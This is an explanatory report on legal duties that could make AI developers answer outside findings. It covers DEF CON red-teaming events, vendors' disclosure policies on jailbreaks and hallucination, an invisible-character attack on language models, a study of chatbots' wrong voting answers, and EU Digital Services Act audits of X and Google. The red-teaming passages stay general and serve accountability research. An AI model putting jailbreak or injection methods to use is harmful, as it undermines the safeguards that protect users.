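# Legal mechanisms that could compel AI developers to respond to external findings

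## External findings and the kinds of duty the law can attach to them

People outside AI companies find many of the faults in AI systems. Academics, security researchers, journalists, campaign groups and volunteers test chatbots, hiring software and other products, then publish the results or send them to the developer. Developers have mostly been free to act on such reports, dispute them or ignore them. Several laws may narrow that freedom. The European Union has the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. Older rules on liability for harm and newer ones on software security may also apply. The main question under each is what a developer must do once an outsider has found a fault.

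### What counts as an external finding

An external finding is evidence of a fault or risk in an AI system, produced by someone who does not work for its developer. It might be a spreadsheet of wrong answers, a statistical comparison of two groups, or a demonstration that a safeguard fails.

An incident, by contrast, is harm that has already happened. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had made up. Nobody had attacked the model, but its output harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. If an academic had shown a month earlier that the model invented case law, that would have been an external finding without an incident. The timing matters because some legal duties start only once harm has occurred.

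An audit is a commissioned check with an agreed scope and a client who expects the result. Independent auditors can produce external findings, but so can people nobody hired. Data access helps researchers make findings by giving them logs, internal test results or other material to study. A right to the data does not determine what the company must do about what researchers find.

A finding also needs a standard to measure the system against. In software security, the usual standard is the vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. McGregor and colleagues use the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. Under that definition, a model has few flaws if its developer says little about its purpose and scope. A statute can supply a standard instead, for instance by prohibiting discrimination regardless of the product's documentation.

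### What developers have done without a legal duty

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Leading AI companies provided their language models, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House. The organisers' announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), puts attendance at 2,244 and names eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that participants tried to elicit political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims of sentience, among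 other things.

The results reached the industry. The event produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, and people from Cohere and Google helped write the report on the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's statement that corporate, government and civil society partners saw it in advance. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the data also went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. But no law obliged any of the eight developers to answer a finding or say which ones it had acted on, and it remains unclear whether any of them changed a model as a result.

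A year later, one developer did respond to external findings. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, offered its model OLMo for testing at DEF CON 2024, where 495 participants produced 200 reports. According to McGregor and colleagues, some of whom judged the reports, a panel assessed whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown one bad answer of a known kind rather than a pattern. It paid out $7,400 in total. One security engineer was frustrated at first because the panel kept refusing his single examples, but he learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350.

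This was a limited response, because the panel ruled on changes to OLMo's documentation. A successful report led to a clearer public description of the hazard but did not by itself lead to a repaired model. Reviewing the reports was still hard work. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review, and spot checks found several reports whose data did not support their arguments. Any law that makes developers examine every report they receive will run into the same difficulties at a larger scale.

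Later public exercises also relied on cooperation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST, in which 457 people enrolled to test three models, for example by trying to get harmful food advice out of a meal planner. The best scorers went on to an in-person event where four model owners had applied to have their products tested. A third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias across nine countries and languages. The follow-up the paper reports from that exercise is by the Singapore government, on matters the testing had identified for further work.

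In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. One commitment was to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, mainly through bounties, which are cash rewards for valid reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score on outside reporting was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies got zero. A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. The commitments had no monitoring or penalties. They were also modest, since a company could earn full marks on outside reporting by running bounties that covered its AI systems, even if it fixed none of the reported faults.

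Many companies do not accept reports of the faults that matter most to the public. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which are the published terms for reporting security problems to a company. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36 per cent), and only 48 mentioned AI-specific problems. Those policies mentioned unauthorised access to data nine times and accepted reports of it every time. They mentioned hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, seven times and excluded it six times. They excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, eight times and accepted them three times. They excluded harmful or insecure output twelve times and accepted it ten times.

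Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI says some issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warns in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. A programmer can often patch an ordinary software bug, but retraining a language model may only make a certain kind of error rarer. This is a good argument against requiring perfect repair, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to look at the evidence and reply.

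The voluntary system does not guarantee replies either. Among the policies that mention AI, 65 per cent give a timeline for responding, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Companies can also change their policies at any time. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several commercial providers that invisible characters could mislead their language models. The researchers got little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

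### Five levels of duty

A law can replace goodwill with a duty at several points between when an AI developer receives a finding and when it fixes the fault. The table shows what each level of duty would mean for the developer and, as a comparison, for a landlord whose tenant reports a leaking gas boiler.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the landlord must do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Keep a channel open for findings | Give tenants a working address for complaints |
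| Assess | Examine what arrives | Send someone to inspect the boiler |
| Report | Tell an authority | Notify the gas safety regulator |
| Explain | Answer with reasons | Write back to say what will happen and why |
| Correct | Fix the fault | Repair or replace the boiler |

A law can impose one of these duties without the others. A developer might have to report a danger to an authority without having to reply to the person who discovered it. It might have to explain its decision, but could do that by giving reasons for leaving the product unchanged. Correction can mean, for example, retraining a model, adding a filter or withdrawing a feature, and how much choice the developer has depends on the law's wording.

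All five are duties on the developer, whereas a regulator's discretion is a power it may choose not to use. The tenant could write to a housing inspector, who might visit the next day or decide that other buildings are more urgent. The landlord must make a repair if the inspector orders it, but not because of the tenant's letter alone. Similarly, under an AI law that says a regulator "may" demand information or changes, an outside finding can persuade the regulator to act, but the developer may have no duty to anyone until it does.

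### Four questions for each law

The same four questions make it possible to compare laws that differ widely in purpose.

1. **Whom does the law bind?** A statute may cover only companies above a certain size, or only certain uses of AI. It may also bind the business that uses a system and leave out the company that built it.
2. **What triggers the duty?** The trigger could be the finding itself, the developer's knowledge of a danger, an injury, a regulator's request or a date in the calendar. An annual audit, for example, falls due whether or not anyone has found a fault.
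3. **What must follow, and by when?** The five levels answer the first half. The second half matters just as much, because a company can put off a duty with no deadline for a long time before anyone can show a breach.
4. **Who can enforce it?** It may be a regulator, a public prosecutor or an injured person with a lawyer. The person who made the finding may have no standing at all, and then depends on one of the others to take an interest.

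### Sample finding A: wrong answers about voting

The first test case is a real study of how AI products answer voters' questions, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions concerned 63 close races, and by late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers.

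In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers on voting logistics, such as deadlines and procedures, were wrong or outdated. Gardner reports that 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The announcement does not give separate rates for the other four products or the size of the October sample. In Spanish, 32 per cent of the voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

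NPR, the US public radio network, reported the study on 2 November and asked the companies about it. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, records their replies. Anthropic said that part of the study had used Claude through its API, the interface for software developers, so some safeguards might have been inactive. The non-profit answered that it had compared API and web responses and found them similar. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's handling of election questions. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That description fits a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, better than a list of questions that people really type.

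Two companies responded to a widely reported finding, one with a technical objection and the other with a general assurance of improvement. Neither had to show anyone what it had checked or changed.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a partnership with Democracy Works to display reliable information on registration and voting. Earlier promises of this kind have had mixed results. In 2024 OpenAI pledged to direct people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found no mention of the site in the GPT-4 answers it collected.

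It is hard to say how much harm the errors did. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), but only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to them for political information. Someone who misses a registration deadline may never learn that a chatbot had the date wrong. A law that requires proof of injury will therefore be hard to apply to sample A, even though the fault is well documented.

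### Sample finding B: a hiring tool that passes fewer women

In Sample B, an invented example, an academic tests a hiring tool that an AI company sells to employers and finds that it passes 30 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men to the next round. A woman's chance of advancing is therefore two-thirds of a man's, a ratio of 0.67. The academic sends these figures to the developer.

The ratio shows a disparity but not its cause. The tool might mark people down for career breaks, which are more common among women, or the two groups of applicants might differ in a qualification the job really requires. The developer would have to investigate before it knew what to correct. The employer decides whether to keep using the tool, so a law may place the duty on the developer, the employer, or both.

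### Sample finding C: a model that helps towards a biological weapon

In Sample C, also hypothetical, outside testers show that a frontier model gives serious help towards a biological weapon, and they send their evidence to the developer. Nobody has used the model this way, and no harm has yet occurred.

The possible harm here is far greater than in the other two cases, and the testers have less leverage. They cannot safely publish the details, so they cannot easily attract the kind of press attention that drew replies about voting errors. A law that applies only after an incident does not help them. They need a law that applies as soon as a developer learns of a serious risk, or a regulator willing to act on evidence that the public cannot see.

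## The Digital Services Act audit: X and its two auditors

The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. By 2025, yearly audits were mandatory for 25 of these services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). They include Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. The Act does not regulate AI models as such, but these services depend on AI to rank posts, recommend videos, find illegal material and, increasingly, answer questions.

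The Act gives paid auditors, one kind of critic, the right to a written response. The case of X, formerly Twitter, shows that this response can contain very little, and that a company can end up not having to respond at all.

### The yearly cycle

The cycle begins with the company examining itself. Under Article 34, it must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. In this Act, systemic risks are society-wide harms of four kinds:

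- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must also consider how its recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), moderation, advertising and data practices influence those risks. It must do all this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

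Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. It can choose which measures to take, such as changing a ranking system, labelling AI-generated images or adding parental controls.

Article 37 of the Act, which BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* reproduces almost in full, requires the company to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks the company's compliance with its duties under the Act, from the wording of its terms of service to its handling of systemic risks. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years running or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer its questions.

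For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the overall opinion is negative if any duty gets a negative. If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor must make operational recommendations on specific measures to achieve compliance, with a suggested timeframe.

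The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which responds to those recommendations. It sends the reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. This is slow for outsiders. X's deadline for its 2024 risk assessment was 28 August, and the second round of reports appeared in late November 2025. On that schedule, someone who reports a fault in September may wait eleven months for the next annual assessment and another three to read it.

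### What Article 37(6) demands

Article 37(6) requires the company to respond to the auditor. The company must "take due account" of the recommendations, with a view to implementing them, and set out in its implementation report the measures it will take. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must justify that decision and set out "any alternative measures" it has taken to deal with the non-compliance.

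Of the five levels of duty, this is a duty to explain. It also requires some assessment, because a company can hardly take due account of a recommendation without examining it. The company must respond within a month, but it has no duty to correct the problem and can reject the recommendation if it explains why.

The word "any" weakens the third part further. It can mean that the company must find another way to comply, or only that it must list whatever else it has done, which may be nothing. The first reading fits the purpose of the audit better, but X acted in line with the second.

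The company remains bound by Articles 34 and 35 even if it refuses. If the auditor was right, the company is still breaking the Act, and the Commission may fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is 1 per cent for lesser offences, such as giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine. Neither the auditor nor the researcher whose work prompted the auditor's concern can impose one.

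It is also unclear who checks the quality of the company's reasons. In a consultation response on the audit rules, the audit firm Forvis Mazars pointed out that the rules did not specify whether the auditor should review the implementation report. BDO expressly gave no opinion on the implementation report X prepared in response to BDO's audit.

### FTI's findings and X's refusals

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI Consulting started X's first audit three months later. Its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), named after X's Irish company, covers the year to 23 August 2024. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) reproduces the findings and recommendations with the company's answer under each.

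FTI gave a negative opinion on Article 34(2), which lists the factors a risk assessment must consider. It had seen no evidence that X had carried out its assessments "in a robust and effective way". It recommended a full assessment of each recommender system and of X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread. X had treated this policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought it might also create risks. Albert adds in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not give it to the auditor.

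The opinion on Article 35(1), the duty to reduce risks, was also negative. X judged its safeguards by how much prohibited content its own systems had missed and users had reported. FTI found no other measure of success and concluded that X could not confirm that the safeguards were reducing risk as intended. It recommended that X set an objective for each safeguard, choose indicators and test the results. It also recommended that X find ways to detect and label generated or manipulated images, audio and video.

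X rejected both sets of recommendations with the same paragraph. It wrote that the Commission was investigating these duties and might interpret them differently from the auditor, so X "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations and will await the EC's decision". It entered "Not applicable" under alternative measures. X repeated the paragraph verbatim to decline changes to its public archive of advertisements.

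X's reason has some merit, because rebuilding a risk assessment to an auditor's specification costs money and the Commission could later ask for something else. But it sets no limit on how long X could wait. The investigation was nine months old when X gave this reason, and Albert reported in December 2025 that the part on systemic risks was still open. X also did not explain why it could not start measuring whether its safeguards worked in the meantime, and the Commission is unlikely ever to object to that.

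X gave substantive reasons for other refusals. FTI had found X's age checks inadequate because X accepted whatever age a user typed in, and recommended a strong verification process that followed a technical standard. X replied that minors were a very small share of its account holders. It also said the standard would involve collecting extra personal data, which the Act says companies need not do to find out whether a user is a minor. Finally, it said the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject. This is a much better explanation because a regulator or researcher can check each claim.

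The company made smaller changes. It fixed a faulty route to its contact page for public authorities, amended its procedure for researchers' data requests, and promised to keep minutes of board discussions of risk reviews.

### BDO's audit

For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm. Albert found that, of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

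BDO examined 75 requirements and gave "positive" or "positive with comments" on 51 of them. It could look only at the design of X's procedures for another 14, because no relevant event had occurred during the period. It reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, which were all under investigation by the Commission and included the risk duties on which FTI had been most critical.

| Duty | FTI's opinion, 2024 | X's answer, 2024 | BDO's opinion, 2025 |
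|---|---|---|---|
| Consider all listed factors in the risk assessment, Art. 34(2) | Negative | Declined, awaiting the Commission | None |
| Reduce systemic risks, Art. 35(1) | Negative | Declined, awaiting the Commission | None |
| Keep a public archive of adverts, Art. 39(1) | Positive with comments | Declined, awaiting the Commission | None |
| Protect minors, Art. 28(1) | Negative | Declined on the merits | Positive or positive with comments |
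| Publish moderation data, Art. 15(1) | Negative | Promised fuller data | Positive or positive with comments |

The fourth row shows how much can depend on the choice of auditor. FTI judged X's protection of minors inadequate, X declined to follow FTI's advice, and a year later BDO had no serious objection. X may have improved its practice in between, or the two firms may have applied different standards.

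BDO gave an overall opinion of "negative" only because of the ten gaps. It wrote that without them the result would have been "positive with comments", and X (2025) drew attention to that sentence in its next implementation report. BDO had made no recommendations, so X had almost nothing else to address and filled many pages with "Not applicable".

Article 37(6) requires a company to respond to its auditor's recommendations. If the auditor withholds an opinion and recommends nothing, the company has nothing to explain. X responded poorly to FTI's criticisms of its risk assessments in 2024, and the 2025 audit made no recommendations on them for X to respond to.

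BDO also checked whether X had complied with Article 37(6). It inspected an implementation report, confirmed that X had set out measures and met the one-month deadline, and rated X's compliance "positive". The report was presumably the one from 2024, since X did not issue its second until September 2025. If so, BDO accepted as compliant a report that declined the main recommendations and offered no alternatives.

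Albert reads the change of auditor as an attempt to start over, because X could expect BDO to hold back criticism. Albert infers this motive from the outcome. The Act does not require a company to keep its auditor, and other EU audit regimes require periodic changes to protect independence. But under the Act a company can also replace its auditor after a bad report without saying why, which leaves its motive open to suspicion.

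### The dispute over withheld opinions

BDO was following industry guidance. It belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. According to Albert, the group advised in a position paper that auditors should in many cases give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the company over it. The official reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the advice is also meant to protect auditors, who may face legal or professional trouble if they give a clear opinion and the Commission later decides the opposite. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their risk duties.

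Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the Act gives auditors no such exemption. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance, and no provision lets them skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. He considers three possible defences. The company can redact sensitive information from the published version, but the auditor must still carry out the assessment. A company's refusal to cooperate might excuse the auditor, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. And a company's right not to incriminate itself is narrow, and in his view protects it only against penalties. He adds that an investigation is a reason to look harder, since it suggests that something may be wrong.

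The auditors' best textual argument is Article 37(5), which requires only an explanation when an auditor "was unable to audit certain specific elements or to express an audit opinion". BDO explained that it had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria, so it could not identify all the risks or design suitable tests. The argument is weak on the word "unable", because an auditor can nearly always imagine that someone else holds better evidence. FTI examined the same company during the same investigation and found enough in X's own files to reach a conclusion. Holznagel's argument is therefore stronger, at least where the auditor has full access and the evidence points clearly one way.

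The Commission could settle the matter by stating which reading it accepts. It had not done so by December 2025, when Albert described auditors as having a free pass.

### When the company must follow a recommendation

An auditor's recommendations can become binding, but only after the European Commission has established a breach. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and other transparency duties. X then had to submit a plan to remedy the breaches. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the terms agreed in July 2026. X has six months to carry out its plan and must then commission an independent audit of the changes. If the audit leads to recommendations, X "will need to fully implement them".

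This duty to correct applies to the same company and involves the same kind of auditor. It took a two-year formal investigation and a decision against X to create it. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, still considered the plan's audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway and clarified several points that X must consider when carrying it out.

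### Google's answers and the industry's figures

Google responded to its second audit far more cooperatively than X did. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. EY tested 352 obligations across the five services and rated 331 of them "positive" or "positive with comments". Google had dealt with 18 of the 21 negative findings by the time it replied.

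Google responded differently to two EY recommendations on Article 16, which obliges platforms to let anyone report illegal content. In the Google Play app, the option to report e-books and audiobooks had disappeared for some users for several months. EY recommended restoring it, and Google did so in June 2025. On YouTube's desktop site, people without a channel could not use one of the reporting menus, and EY recommended that YouTube consider opening it to everyone. Google replied that it was considering this and would determine how far a change was "necessary and appropriate", since those people could use a web form instead.

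Google rejected nothing outright, and this answer was the closest it came to a refusal. Such an answer can be harder to challenge than a plain no because it commits the company to nothing and gives critics no decision to dispute.

Google was also more willing to accept recommendations partly because EY asked for less. FTI wanted X to assess each of its recommender systems again. EY's main advice on Google's systemic risks was to document the reasons for its risk scores better, reword three risk descriptions and improve some templates and trackers. A company can do all of that without changing what its users see, so the share of recommendations it accepts is a poor guide to how seriously it takes criticism.

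KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors, compared results across the industry. The table gives the share of individual opinions in each category.

| Opinion on each duty | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Part of the apparent improvement is probably real. But the three categories add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X's negative opinions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) counted against the industry in 2024 but were left out of the 2025 figures, with no evidence that X had changed anything. The second round also included four newly audited services.

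Results on systemic risk were weaker. KPMG found that 30 per cent of opinions on the duty to reduce risks were fully positive in 2025, while auditors reached no conclusion in 17 per cent of cases. Overall opinions barely changed, because a single failure makes the whole audit negative. Nineteen of the 23 services in the study received a negative overall opinion. Because negative opinions are so common, receiving one causes a company little embarrassment, and Google complained in its report that the negative label gives a distorted picture.

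### The auditors' case for caution

Parts of the Act suit auditors, who are used to checking things they can count. EY, which audited Google, treated a duty as breached if, among other things, the error rate exceeded 5 per cent. When Google Maps, Play and Shopping rejected a report of illegal content, they had to tell the person who made it how to challenge the decision. They failed to do so in 2 of the 30 cases EY sampled (6.7 per cent), so EY gave a negative opinion.

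No comparable test exists for whether a company has properly assessed a threat to elections. BDO warned that risk assessment is inherently a matter of judgement, that different acceptable methods can produce materially different results, and that experts may miss risks nobody has seen before. Forvis Mazars wanted to leave some requirements until the second round, when companies and auditors would share an understanding of the criteria. KPMG also sees a need for more guidance on Articles 34 and 35. These requests are reasonable because an auditor who invents a standard may get it wrong, and a company that has spent heavily to meet it may then have to start again.

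Auditors had to work without guidance. Holznagel found that EY, in auditing Facebook, mostly copied out the text of each duty, added Meta's own definition where there was one, and checked Facebook against that. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so Meta was setting part of the standard for its own audit. EY also gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, on the grounds that algorithms may not work as intended, but that possibility is why anyone worried about an AI system would want it tested.

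Auditors could use existing public standards instead of inventing their own or adopting the company's. FTI, for example, applied published readability tests to X's terms of service and named them, so X and others could see how it had reached its view. Albert notes that even FTI's criticisms were largely about procedure. FTI faulted X for failing to assess and measure its risks, but did not itself estimate how dangerous the service was.

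### Whether outside findings must enter the process

The audit gives the auditor's recommendations some legal weight. Evidence from a campaign group or a volunteer tester must first enter the process, which it might do through the company's risk assessment, the audit, or the Board's yearly report.

Under recital 90 of the Act, the most relevant text for the risk assessment, companies "should ensure" that they base their approach on "the best available information and scientific insights". They should test their assumptions with the groups most affected and, "where appropriate", involve independent experts and civil society organisations. A good external finding is part of the best available information. But recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles and create no duties of their own. No provision obliges companies to log a tester's report,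 reply to it or mention it in the assessment.

An outside finding may still help the Commission to prove a breach later, if it decides to bring a case. Article 34 requires a company to assess its risks diligently, and one that has overlooked well-publicised evidence will struggle to show that it did. In May 2026 the Commission ruled against the online marketplace Temu for failing to assess diligently the risk of illegal products on its site. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) describes this as the first breach decision under the Act's rules on risk assessment. The decision confirms that a company can break the law by producing an inadequate assessment, as well as by producing none.

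The auditor has slightly more reason to consider outside findings. Under the detailed audit rules, an auditor with "reasonable doubts" about compliance must run tests, including on algorithms. Holznagel argues that outside signs of trouble, including substantive feedback from civil society, should raise such doubts. He finds it hard to see how anyone could lack doubts about recommender systems after years of research and press reports. That is his interpretation, and the audits he read do not suggest that EY shared it.

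The Act requires the audit report to list any third parties the auditor consulted, which permits consultation without requiring it. While the Commission was drafting the audit rules, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, by the German think tank SNV, recommended that auditors "at least be encouraged, if not required" to consult civil society. It also recommended that evidence of risks include all types of research, not just studies by vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved to receive a company's non-public data. This second point matters most for community testers, because few of them will ever have that status.

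The European Board for Digital Services' yearly report on systemic risks is the most open of the three. For the July 2026 edition, the Board received submissions from more than 30 organisations, including fact-checkers, children's charities and digital rights groups. The report also included risks that companies had not identified, but only if several independent experts had corroborated them.

However, a finding's inclusion in the report does not create any duty. The Board states that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35 or an assessment of whether any company has complied. The report also does not single out good practices. Even if it says that several research groups have found the same danger on services like a company's own, the company does not have to respond.

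The available evidence suggests that companies use this freedom. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe made recommendations after the first round of risk reports, then compared the second round with the first. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* records "no meaningful evolution" in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and civic discourse. The two groups are not neutral, because they were judging the response to their own advice. But the companies had a year to act on it, and no law required them to explain why they had not.

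The Act imposes fuller duties towards outsiders who report illegal content. Article 16 requires platforms to provide a channel for reports of specific illegal items, decide on them with care, and tell the person who reported the item what was decided and how to challenge it. These duties cover receiving and assessing reports and, to a degree, explaining decisions. A biased ranking system or a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date is not usually an item of illegal content, so platforms do not owe these duties to the person who discovers it.

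### The three sample findings

Sample A concerned American voters, so the Act does not cover it. Suppose the same researchers had tested AI Overviews in Google Search before a European election and found similar errors. The Act lists effects on elections among its systemic risks, so Google would have to assess and reduce them, but it would not have to respond to the researchers. If EY used their evidence to recommend a fix, Google would have to respond to that recommendation in writing within a month, by which time the election would probably be over.

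The third round of audits, which covers 2025–26 and is due to be published in late November 2026, may be somewhat more useful here. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, it is the first to include the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Signing the code is voluntary, but auditors must check whether the companies that signed have kept their commitments, which are more definite and so easier to test than "civic discourse".

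The developer in sample B does not run a very large platform, so none of these duties apply to it. They would apply if LinkedIn's job recommendations showed a similar disparity, because LinkedIn is a designated service and discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights.

Sample C mostly falls outside the Act too. The Act lists public security as a risk, but it requires designated services to assess that risk, not the developers of frontier models. A platform that built such a model into its service would have to consider the danger before launch if the feature was likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The testers could send their evidence to the platform, its auditor and the Commission, but none of them would have to reply.

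## Researcher access to platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission has fined X for breaking this rule, and a court in Berlin has ordered X to comply with it. With a company's own data, researchers can produce findings that are much harder to dismiss. The right to data does not settle whether the company must act on those findings.

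### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers need a legal right to this data because they can learn little about a subject such as an election by scrolling, and a company can block or charge for the tools that collect posts in bulk. Researchers apply directly to the company for access.

Article 40(4) covers data that the company does not make public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Only vetted researchers can obtain this data.

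| | Public data, Art. 40(12) | Non-public data, Art. 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |
| Must the researcher promise to publish? | No | Yes, free of charge |

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe conditions that apply to both kinds of data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

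The rule on research organisations most affects volunteers and campaign groups. A community tester without a university post can qualify for public data but not for a company's internal records. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, cannot help with requests for public data. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to apply to the company directly, and to check whether public data would meet their needs before they ask for anything more.

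### From application to access

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications for non-public data. Their three-person team from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal opened.

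Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the company's country decides. The Dutch team applied in the Netherlands and received their answer from Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base. Ireland is home to 15 of the 25 services the Commission had designated by September 2025, so its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications.

Applicants must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare their independence and disclose their funding. They must describe the data they want and explain why they need it and for how long. They must also identify the risks to privacy and security, say how they will manage them, and promise to publish their results. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds to help researchers frame their requests, but researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed.

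The regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons and sets a new date. Goanta and Iamnitchi learned on 19 February 2026 that their application had failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator wanted fuller evidence of data security and commercial independence, among other things. Although they worked full time at universities, it also found that they had not proved they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

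If an application succeeds, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets when access must start and end and how the company must provide it. For sensitive data, this may be through a secure computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not remove it. The regulator also publishes a summary of the request on the portal.

The company can ask the regulator to change the request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities, for instance by exposing trade secrets. The regulator then considers how likely and serious the harm would be and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Commercial interests may justify tighter security, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse access.

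A company that disagrees with the regulator's decision can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline. If it agrees, the time limits for requesting mediation, appointing a mediator and reaching a settlement add up to 65 working days. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, although either side can go to court at any point.

The company must then give researchers access to the data and tell the regulator within three working days that it has done so. It must also supply codebooks and other documents that explain the data. It may not forbid standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows this.

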